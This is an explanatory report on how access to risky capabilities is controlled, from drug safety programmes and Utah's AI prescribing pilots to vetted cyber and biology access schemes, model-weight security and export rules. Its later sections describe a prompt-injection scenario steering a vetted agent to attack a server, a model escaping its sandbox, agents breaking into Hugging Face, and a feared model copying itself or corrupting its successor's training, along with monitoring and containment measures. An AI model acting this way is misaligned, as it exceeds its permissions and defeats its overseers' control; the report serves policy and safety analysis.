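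The FDA has since loosened the rules. During the COVID-19 pandemic it let patients test for pregnancy at home. Reported pregnancies stayed stable, although nobody knew how many patients had used home tests. FDA reviewers advised against keeping home tests because some patients had faked results. The agency chose a compromise that took effect in August 2026: tests before treatment must take place in a medical setting, but doctors may accept home tests afterwards. The FDA also abolished the 19-day wait and stopped requiring doctors to record monthly counselling for patients who cannot become pregnant.

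### What happened when regulators removed controls

If a control keeps people from getting a useful drug, more people should get it after the control ends. Regulators recently ended controls on the drugs clozapine and buprenorphine.

Clozapine is the only medicine the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that does not respond to other drugs. It can also destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. In 1975, six months after clozapine was introduced in Finland, 17 patients there developed this side effect and eight died (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*). In the United States, a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) set up in 2015 required prescribers and pharmacies to be certified, patients to be registered, and a blood count to be on record before a pharmacy could dispense the drug.

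A late blood test could therefore interrupt treatment for a serious illness. *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* reports testimony to FDA advisers in November 2024 that delays had led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and some suicide attempts. The testimony shows that interruptions could be dangerous but not how often they occurred. In *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, a national survey, however, two-thirds of the clozapine prescribers who responded said the programme's positive features outweighed its negative ones. This result excludes any doctors who avoided prescribing clozapine because of the paperwork.

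The advisers voted 14 to 1 to end the programme. The FDA stopped expecting people to comply with it in February 2025 and formally ended it in June. The agency still recommends the same blood tests, but pharmacists no longer need a result before dispensing clozapine. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* explains that the risk is highest in the first month and minimal after a year, so the programme had kept requiring tests for many patients long after most of their risk had passed.

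Preusch and colleagues examined the records of 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the trends before and after a policy change. New clozapine prescriptions did not jump immediately, but the rate then rose from 12.14 per 10,000 person-months to 26.45 by April 2026. The share of patients taking the drug rose from about 6% to 7%. An estimated 20% to 30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from it.

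Even that rise is uncertain. The average number of patients starting clozapine each month fell from 154 to 140. The rate went up because the number of eligible patients in the database shrank faster, so part of the increase may reflect changes in the database. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether more patients developed the blood disorder.

Buprenorphine treats opioid addiction but is itself an opioid. Until the end of 2022, doctors needed a federal permission, the "X-waiver", to prescribe it for addiction. According to *At a Crossroads*, a history of the waiver, the rules capped how many patients each doctor could treat and generally required eight hours of training. *Changes in Buprenorphine Prescribing in Community Health Centers* reports that only 6% of American physicians had the waiver before the requirement ended. *High-volume buprenorphine prescribers* notes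 that fewer than 30% of people with opioid addiction receive medication for it.

In April 2021 the US government dropped the training requirement for clinicians treating up to 30 patients with buprenorphine. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* compared the number of prescribers in communities in four states with earlier trends. By May 2022 the change was associated with 3.2% more prescribers in Kentucky, 6.9% fewer in Ohio and no overall difference in Massachusetts or New York.

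Congress repealed the waiver itself in December 2022, so from 2023 clinicians could prescribe buprenorphine with an ordinary registration for controlled drugs. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* studied the repeal using an interrupted time series. Emergency physicians' monthly prescriptions had been falling by about 18 each month. After the repeal, that decline was no longer statistically significant, but prescriptions did not increase. Doctors in other specialties or states may have responded differently.

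Other obstacles clearly mattered too. In a network of community health centres, the odds that a clinician prescribed buprenorphine rose about sixfold between 2016 and 2021, while the waiver was still required. Clinics that wanted to offer the treatment could evidently do so despite the requirement. Years of special rules may also have taught other clinicians to see prescribing the drug as someone else's job, in which case repeal would take time to work. The studies cannot separate these explanations. Either way, the number of people who lack access under a control is a poor estimate of how many will gain it when the control ends.

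### Utah's AI prescriber

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments. Nolla Health, a New York company, runs the system through an app. Most access control for AI limits who may use a system, while this pilot limits what the system may do. It still shows how a regulator can widen a permission as evidence accumulates.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Nolla's AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe isotretinoin or any other oral drug. It must also block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

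ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how patients use the company's app. A patient proves their identity, consents, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

In the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients and lasts at least eight weeks, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that these reviews will be weekly, while the state and the company describe a monthly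 sample of at least 10%.

Nolla moves to the next stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its decisions, no patient suffers a serious side effect, and the state approves the move in writing. The company must report a critical failure or severe side effect within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

A licensed physician's name appears on each prescription, so someone who could lose their licence remains responsible. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. But Utah can relax only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

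The early stages can provide only limited evidence of safety. If 3% of patients had a serious side effect, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. By the same reasoning, seeing none among 500 patients would rule out only rates above about 0.6%. That may be enough for acne creams, whose risks doctors already know well, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

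Agreement with physicians is also hard to measure, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, which raised the share approved by at least one physician to 97%. Only the second figure would pass a 95% threshold. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

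In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the pilot only after it was live. The state kept the pilot going and set up a working group with the board. It has since removed two drugs from Doctronic's list and changed how the company earns more freedom. Doctronic could previously advance after filling 250 prescriptions in total, but it now has to fill 250 in each group of medicines to gain more freedom with that group.

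### What AI developers could borrow

Licensed intermediaries could vouch for users whom AI companies cannot assess themselves. A university's biosafety officer, for example, could vouch for its virologists, much as a doctor does for a patient, and lose that authority after vouching carelessly. Doctors attached the yellow stickers even for some patients they had not tested, so companies should ask the officer for evidence.

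Graded controls also transfer well from medicine to AI. The tiers that Marshall and colleagues propose for biology questions resemble drug schedules, which restrict the riskiest drugs most. Utah's change to the Doctronic pilot suggests that a researcher's good record with one kind of request should not automatically qualify them to make a more dangerous kind.

Monitoring after release is useful for models too, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack will try to hide it, while a patient with a rash has every reason to tell a doctor. AI companies therefore have to search their own records for misuse, and they may hear nothing about harm that happens elsewhere. iPLEDGE is also an imperfect comparison for checks on AI users, because most isotretinoin patients want to avoid the harm it exists to prevent, and even then some become pregnant. Controlled drugs are a closer comparison, because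 some patients lie to get them.

A patient's supply of medicine also runs out. An isotretinoin patient who fails a check has at most a month's capsules left, and the FDA traced only one to eight pregnancies per reporting period to leftover capsules. A user can keep a model's answer indefinitely and copy it for anyone. Cutting off the user only withholds future answers, so an AI company needs to do more of its checking before it gives the first one.

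Drug trials are possible because a medicine has a defined use. Researchers can give a cream to people with acne and count how many improve. A general-purpose model can help with vaccine design, tax returns and many other tasks, and no trial could cover them all. Nolla's system is easier to test because it can choose only from a short list of treatments for one condition. A developer could similarly offer biologists a model limited to one kind of task and test it thoroughly on that task, but the model would lack much of what makes a general one useful.

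## Deciding who may use a restricted model

A company that keeps a model from the public still has to decide who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic itself chose the first outside users of its strongest model. OpenAI instead took applications from security workers and relaxed its safeguards for those it approved. By October Anthropic had moved its hand-picked users into an application scheme too.

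Both schemes concern cybersecurity. Security staff often need an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, to prove that the flaw is real or that a repair has worked. An intruder can use the same exploit to break in.

### Anthropic's hand-picked list

Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company did not plan to release the model to the public, but gave it to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

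Accounts of the project put its size at 50, 150 or 200 organisations, depending on the date and on who is counted. Anthropic named 11 outside partners at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. These are the "roughly 50 initial partners" in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company added about 150 more, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

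Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of the partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. The company declined to name them, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

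A short list has advantages. Anthropic could examine each member closely, and a repair to widely used software protects millions of people who never use the model. But Anthropic published no criteria by which an organisation it had overlooked could qualify, although maintainers of open-source software could apply separately. The choice also affected competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depend on which models an AI company lets them use.

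The list also could not grow fast enough. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which was too many for it to choose by hand.

### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI's scheme began as Trusted Access for Cyber, and the company now runs it under the name Daybreak. OpenAI has three tiers. Standard is for everyone and covers ordinary secure programming, such as reviewing and patching code. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work that the normal safeguards tend to block, such as analysing malware or responding to a break-in. Daybreak Red is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. At the end of November 2026 the main models were available as follows:

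| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Normal safeguards | Normal safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Normal safeguards | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
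| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Some models answer Blue users more readily. Red users get this too, along with access to models that nobody else can use. OpenAI loosens restrictions on its newest general models only for Red users. It is working on doing the same for Blue users with Astra, so Blue users may get each new model's full abilities some months after Red users do.

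A freelance researcher who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and be in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. She must also turn on a stricter sign-in setting and register a hardware security key, a small device containing a secret that nobody can copy off it. Someone who tricks her out of her password still cannot sign in without the device. A passkey stored on her phone does not count. Only then can she start the identity check. OpenAI considers the result along with her intended use, the risks, and how much she could contribute to security more widely.

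If she later removes the key or turns off the setting, she can lose her approval. To regain it, she has to fix the problem, prove her identity again and go through another review, with no guarantee of success. This is strict, but stealing a vetted researcher's account may be easier than passing the vetting. After correcting a technical fault in its own verification process, OpenAI also cut off the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply.

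Companies apply separately, through an administrator, and can request Red, which individuals cannot. Approval does not change the company's access by itself. For API use, an owner of the company's account must turn on Daybreak for a specific project other than the default one, and the company's software must then specify it in each request. This lets the security team get fewer refusals while the company's customer-service chatbot keeps the normal safeguards.

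For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses. A thief who stole a customer company's credentials would still have to send requests through that company's network.

Members may not resell Daybreak, build it into a product for customers or pass on requests from outsiders. Paying OpenAI more does not guarantee approval, and some safeguards remain even in Red.

### One exploit at three levels

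OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how an earlier version of the scheme worked, using two linked requests about a critical flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites.

The first request was for a working exploit based on public descriptions of the flaw. GPT-5.5 refused under normal safeguards and offered safer help, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, it wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on, and instructions.

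The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined this one and offered to help the user check systems they owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for specialised work, wrote a program to attack the site and used it to break into a local test server.

The normal safeguards stopped the user from getting an exploit, and Trusted Access stopped them from using one against a live system. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to be much more capable.

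OpenAI picked these examples, so they are weak evidence of how consistently the levels behave. The second request contained only a web address, with no sign that the site's owner had agreed to a test, so only OpenAI's earlier checks on the user could justify GPT-5.5-Cyber's help.

### Anthropic switches to applications

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program that relaxed the safeguards on its less powerful models for approved security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company combined the two programs in October. By then anyone could use Fable, a version of Mythos with tighter safeguards, but those safeguards blocked most security work.

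All three tiers of the new programme include Mythos. Defense covers work such as malware analysis and is the only tier open to individuals. Red Team adds authorised attacks on computer systems. Specialized has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids, flight systems and the networks banks use to transfer money. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

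Glasswing's members move into the Specialized tier. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what Red Team access does not let them do. Anthropic tells most infrastructure operators working on defence that they do not need Specialized access, so being on the old Glasswing list is still an advantage.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence that applicants need. A security-testing firm can qualify for Red Team with a recognised accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and proof of recent work, such as a client reference. Anthropic prefers links to public registers and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

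Having somebody outside the company vouch for applicants is much better than asking them to describe their purpose. Other requirements rest on the applicant's word. A Red Team applicant attests that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices, much as doctors used a yellow sticker to attest that an isotretinoin patient had taken a pregnancy test.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Two days is enough time to check an applicant's identity and look at the application, but hardly enough for an investigation like the one behind a security clearance. Anthropic partly makes up for the limited vetting by allowing each organisation at most 75 Red Team users or 25 Specialized users. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until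 it is back within the limit.

### Access to biology models

In biology, OpenAI vets institutions. It at first offered GPT-Rosalind, its family of life sciences models, only to qualified corporate customers in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. Those customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

Under OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an organisation with a business contract applies for access in its own name. University laboratories can now apply too. At an American university without such a contract, the head of a laboratory applies on its behalf. A university email address alone does not give colleagues in other departments access. Members may use the models only for internal work and may not offer them to outsiders through a product or an AI agent.

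GPT-Rosalind has two access tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday science, such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for work at the frontier and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery users get an older model and need a further review to move to the Research tier. OpenAI also monitors them more strictly, which makes sense because it has less reason to trust them.

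Organisations that want to use OpenAI's general models for biology can apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. They have to provide information about themselves and what they plan to do.

Vetting institutions suits biology because many experiments need a laboratory, and a laboratory has managers who can answer for its work. But it leaves an independent biologist with fewer ways to get access than a freelance security researcher. It also relies on the institution being honest, and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian Soviet organization, secretly developed biological weapons.

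Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on in every tier of the cyber programme, so a company it trusts to attack a power grid gets no extra help with biological viruses.

### Matching access to risk

These schemes are examples of "differential access", which means shaping access to a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Withholding a model from everyone can backfire, because attackers may steal it, build their own or use an open-weight model that is nearly as good, while law-abiding defenders go without.

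Proponents of differential access describe three strategies. A developer can promote access to low-risk capabilities by opening them to everyone and helping important defenders adopt them. It can manage access to riskier capabilities by vetting and monitoring users and favouring those whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. It can deny access to the most dangerous capabilities by default and admit only a few users. Glasswing combined the first and last strategies, since Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from nearly everyone but offered the chosen organisations and other participants up to $100 million of free use.

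In choosing a strategy, developers should also consider how much damage an attack on the defending organisation would do and whether that organisation could use a powerful model safely. A small water company may matter a great deal to its town but have nobody who can secure its account. A trusted operator could run the model for the company and hand over only the results.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes tiers of access to AI models, run by regulators or national AI safety institutes instead of developers. The first tier, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download anonymously. The second, for exploration, serves researchers and businesses, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as models become more capable. The third is for frontier models, which only vetted organisations may use and nobody may download.

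Regulators would assess each model's capability, autonomy, potential for harm in its field, intended use and safety record. They would place the model in the highest tier indicated by any one of these factors, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the first tier by calling it educational.

A public body would have no sales to lose by refusing a customer. But Toh and Jain's rule would also restrict harmless systems. It puts anything offered for autonomous operation in the top tier, so a simple program that sorts invoices overnight would be available only to vetted organisations. Putting each model in one tier is also less precise than OpenAI's existing approach, Daybreak, which lets most people use GPT-6 Sol for ordinary work and requires vetting only for help with sensitive tasks.

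### An invented example of vetting errors

Imagine that 10,000 honest people and 10 malicious ones apply to a programme. Its vetting admits 95% of the honest applicants and 20% of the malicious ones. The programme refuses 500 honest people to stop 8 malicious ones, and 2 malicious people get in. More than 98% of those it refuses are honest, so a refusal is very weak evidence against anyone.

The balance shifts with the strictness of the vetting and the number of attackers. All the figures in this table are invented, and every case has 10,000 honest applicants:

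| Malicious applicants | Honest admitted | Malicious admitted | Honest people refused | Malicious people stopped | Honest refusals per malicious person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 20% | 500 | 8 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 2,000 | 9 | 222 |
| 100 | 95% | 20% | 500 | 80 | 6.25 |

As vetting gets stricter, it refuses more honest people for each additional attacker it stops. Moving from the loosest vetting to the original version stops three more attackers but refuses 400 more honest people, and moving from the original to the strictest version stops one more attacker but refuses another 1,500 honest people.

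Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the attackers would do. If each wrongly refused person loses $1,000 worth of work, the original vetting costs $500,000. It pays for itself if the average attacker it stops would have used the model to do more than $62,500 of extra damage. A ransomware gang might easily do that, but a teenager defacing websites probably would not. The strictest vetting costs another $1.5 million to stop one more person, which is much easier to justify if it prevents a pandemic than if it prevents an ordinary break-in.

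Averages are misleading when a single attacker could cause a catastrophe. If ten malicious applicants each have an independent 20% chance of getting in, the chance of keeping all of them out is only about 11%. Raising that to 90% would require vetting that admits only about 1% of malicious applicants.

Attackers can also try again, as Anthropic lets people reapply seven days after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, about half of the malicious applicants would get in within three attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a company may recognise a forged document the second time, or a forger may work out what went wrong the first time. OpenAI does not tell applicants the details of the checks behind a failed verification, which makes forgery harder but leaves honest people guessing about what to fix.

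A company would struggle to fill in this table with its own numbers. It won't know that it admitted a malicious person unless it catches them later, and it may never find out which of the people it refused were honest.

### What identity does not prove

When OpenAI described its scheme in May 2026, it wrote that widening access would require more confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check helps establish only who the user is.

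A passport does not show what somebody intends to do. Professional evidence helps a little more, since a person with a long public record of reporting flaws would risk their career by misusing the model. But a testing certificate mainly proves skill, which criminals also need. An honest tester may also later become disgruntled or short of money.

Authorisation is a separate problem, because even a genuine security tester has no right to attack a bank without the bank's agreement, and the AI company is not a party to that agreement. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI's members must promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. Both companies still rely heavily on the member's word for each new target.

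An AI company could require users to prove that they control a live website before letting its model attack the site. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often check this by asking the applicant to post a code on the site. A consultant testing a client's website would need the client to post the code, which would also show that the client had agreed. The method wouldn't help with a downloaded program, because anyone can study it on their own computer and then attack the people who use it.

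Limiting access to approved network addresses does not solve this problem either, because it controls where requests come from but not what the model is used to attack. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, although it exempts some organisations.

### Companies, resellers and AI agents

When a company applies, the provider vets the company, but the company's employees use the model. Anthropic lets a company add people to Red Team or Specialized only if they belong to the team named in its application. Its rules for Defense are looser. On the Team plan, every user in the organisation gets access, and an administrator cannot limit access to the security staff.

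Resellers are a harder case because the provider may not know who the end user is. The platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 was selling Claude to virologists Anthropic had never checked. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from serving outsiders and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme.

Anthropic decides case by case, based on how much control the applicant's customers would have. A security firm can apply to use Claude on a client's behalf if its own staff run the model and review everything the client receives. A company can also apply to sell a defensive product built on Claude if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, because those customers would in effect be unvetted users.

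Deciding who may use a model also involves AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If several agents share a key, a provider may not be able to tell which of them sent a request, and revoking the key cuts them all off.

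Even a perfect credential would not show what an agent is about to do. The same model can respond differently to the same input, and an attacker can plant instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, a vetted security company might send an agent to examine a suspicious website that contains hidden instructions to attack someone else's server. If the agent then asked a restricted model for help, the request would come from an approved company, project and network address, even though nobody at the company wanted the attack. OpenAI requires software to ask for Daybreak in each request, but this may not help, because an agent that writes its own requests could include the setting.

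Agents also hand work to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues explain that each handover should narrow the permission. For example, a company with permission to test a client's whole website could let one agent test a single server, and that agent could let a helper agent read the server's files but not change them. OAuth, a common standard for giving a program limited access on a user's behalf, handles a single handover well but was not built for long chains. A provider at the end of a chain may be unable to trace a request back to the person who authorised it.

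Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a thief or a misdirected agent can use them. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense, and it recommends a system that gives short-lived credentials to a particular running program. Such a system helps a company find and shut down one faulty agent without stopping the others, but the company has to notice the fault first.

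## Controlling access to model weights and internals

Vetting users works only while the company keeps the model's weights to itself. OpenAI can cut off a Daybreak member because every request passes through computers it controls. It could not cut off a member who was running a copy of the weights on their own machines, without filters or logs.

Someone who holds a copy of the model can also retrain it to remove its refusals, using collected examples of it answering harmful requests. This takes far less computing power than building the model did.

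Model weights can leak even when a developer vets the people who receive them. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted a copy online, where anyone could download it. Most hobbyists cannot run the largest models, which need many specialised chips, but a government or criminal group that can rent the chips can.

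### From chat window to download

A company can offer much more than a chat window without handing over the weights. Each step in this table gives the user more freedom and the provider less control:

| Step | What the user can do | What the provider gives up | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Type requests and read answers | Control over what people do with the answers | The model's instructions and tools, filters, logs, the power to ban |
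| API | Send requests in bulk from their own software, with their own standing instructions | Control over the setting, and often knowledge of who the end user is | Filters, logs, limits on volume, the power to ban |
| Fine-tuning | Train a private version that the provider hosts | Some control over how the model behaves, including what it refuses | The power to screen the training examples and delete the private version |
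| Internal inspection | See or alter the model's calculations as it works | Secrets about the design, and perhaps parts of the weights | The complete file, logs, the power to end access |
| Download | Run, alter and share the model | All technical control | Licence terms, which it would have to enforce in court |

Providers that offer models through an API worry most about intermediaries. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required services that pass on direct access to its models to get its approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). A company that only uses a model for features in its own app does not need this approval.

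A company can fine-tune a model to follow its house style, but fine-tuning can also weaken the model's refusals. When the provider hosts the fine-tuned model, it can still run its own filters around it, which is a large advantage over letting the company download the weights.

Users can sometimes learn about a model's internals from an API that was not meant to reveal them. Some APIs return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or part of a word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research that used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. Someone who can see the model's activations and gradients has a better chance of reconstructing parts of the model, or even its weights. Activations are the values a model computes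 on the way to an answer, and gradients show how a small change to each weight would change the result.

Kembery and colleagues recommend testing a model separately under each kind of access, because a model that resists misuse in a chat window may not resist it after fine-tuning. They also suggest that developers look for reversible ways to meet users' needs, such as fine-tuning through an API, before considering publishing weights. A provider can close a fine-tuning service the same day it discovers a problem.

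### Guarding the weights

Stealing weights means copying a file, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The owner cannot block all access to the file, because researchers need it for experiments and the servers that answer customers need working copies.

Companies can still limit how many places and people a thief could exploit. They can keep copies of the weights on a few isolated systems and have most researchers run experiments through tools that don't let anyone copy them. They can also cap how fast data leaves those systems, so that sending out a file as large as the weights would take a long time. These measures, like a laboratory's technology control plan, depend on staff following them every day.

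OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitoring them continuously and keeping detailed logs. Staff need more than a password to reach the weights, and more than one person has to approve access. The second approval is especially useful against insiders, because a bribed or blackmailed employee would need an accomplice. OpenAI also commits to independent security assessments.

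A list of safeguards does not show which attackers they would stop. RAND addressed this in 2024 with five security levels for weights, each defined by the strongest attacker it should withstand:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who put moderate effort into a target |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by the most capable states |
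| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind relate their protection of weights to these levels, according to the forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*. This makes their commitments easier to compare, but outsiders still have to trust each company's judgement that it has reached a level. A convincing test of SL5 would require attackers as good as those of a leading intelligence agency.

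Besides costing more money, higher security levels slow down every researcher who loses direct access to the weights. A company racing its competitors therefore has a reason to stop at the level its customers and regulators will accept.

### Government limits on weights

Model weights can be stolen, but a company may also publish them or send copies to data centres abroad. The US government has considered limits on both publication and transfers abroad.

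In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reviewed whether to restrict the publication of model weights. Its *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* covers three options: restricting publication, monitoring models and building the capacity to respond, or accepting and even subsidising openness. Restrictions could have ranged from licences for companies that receive weights to a ban on wide distribution.

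The case for restrictions was that they could make biological weapons harder to develop and stop rival countries from building on American models. NTIA weighed this against the loss to outside researchers who study models for safety and bias, and the risk that investment and talent would move to countries with looser rules. US restrictions would not remove the danger if other countries kept publishing comparable models.

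The review also showed that a size threshold can easily miss harmful models. The government's definition of a dual-use foundation model started at around 10 billion parameters, but people were already using open models well below that size to make sexual images of children.

NTIA recommended monitoring without immediate restrictions. This avoided banning models on limited evidence, but monitoring cannot undo a release that turns out to be dangerous.

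In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time, under code 4E091. That entry covered closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, and the bureau would usually have refused to grant one. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could have qualified for an exception. The rule controlled the weights themselves, so a foreign customer could still have used the same model through an API.

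The rule exempted all published weights, however large the model, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. A company with a more powerful closed model would therefore have needed permission to share its weights with one foreign firm, but not to publish them. Officials judged that the benefits of open models still outweighed the risks, and there was little point in restricting a closed model if foreigners could download a better one. The rule was meant to protect closed models' lead over open ones, so it would have protected less as that lead shrank.

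The threshold would also have become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a model just below the threshold could soon outperform an older one well above it.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department objected to the rule's complexity and burden on companies, and promised a replacement. The government then acted against particular models, most notably in June 2026, when the department used its export powers against models already on the market. Unlike this case-by-case approach, the rule's numerical threshold would have let companies check in advance whether they were above it.

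### Which staff may use an unreleased model

A model's first users are employees of the company that develops it. Kembery and colleagues noted in 2024 that research on access had focused on the public and largely neglected people inside the company.

Giving staff access to a model is risky even when they have been vetted, because the model itself may misbehave. Employees often let a model write code, run programs and use company systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a model working against its developer's wishes could run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor. Both could happen long before the model is released.

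OpenAI met a milder version of this problem in 2026, after allowing limited internal use of a model trained to work on a task for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* adds that the model had got around its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and that staff regained access weeks later. It also reports that a search for a published standard for when a company may resume after such a pause found only phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level".

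Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since tightened its rules. As of November, a model and its safeguards had to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models look for ways out. Monitors track everything its most capable research models do. If one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.

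Before other employees can use the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Staff can then use it with the internet and company systems. This may be the riskiest step, since the model gains powerful permissions after less testing than the public version will get. OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools and examines the alerts before deciding whether to release the model.

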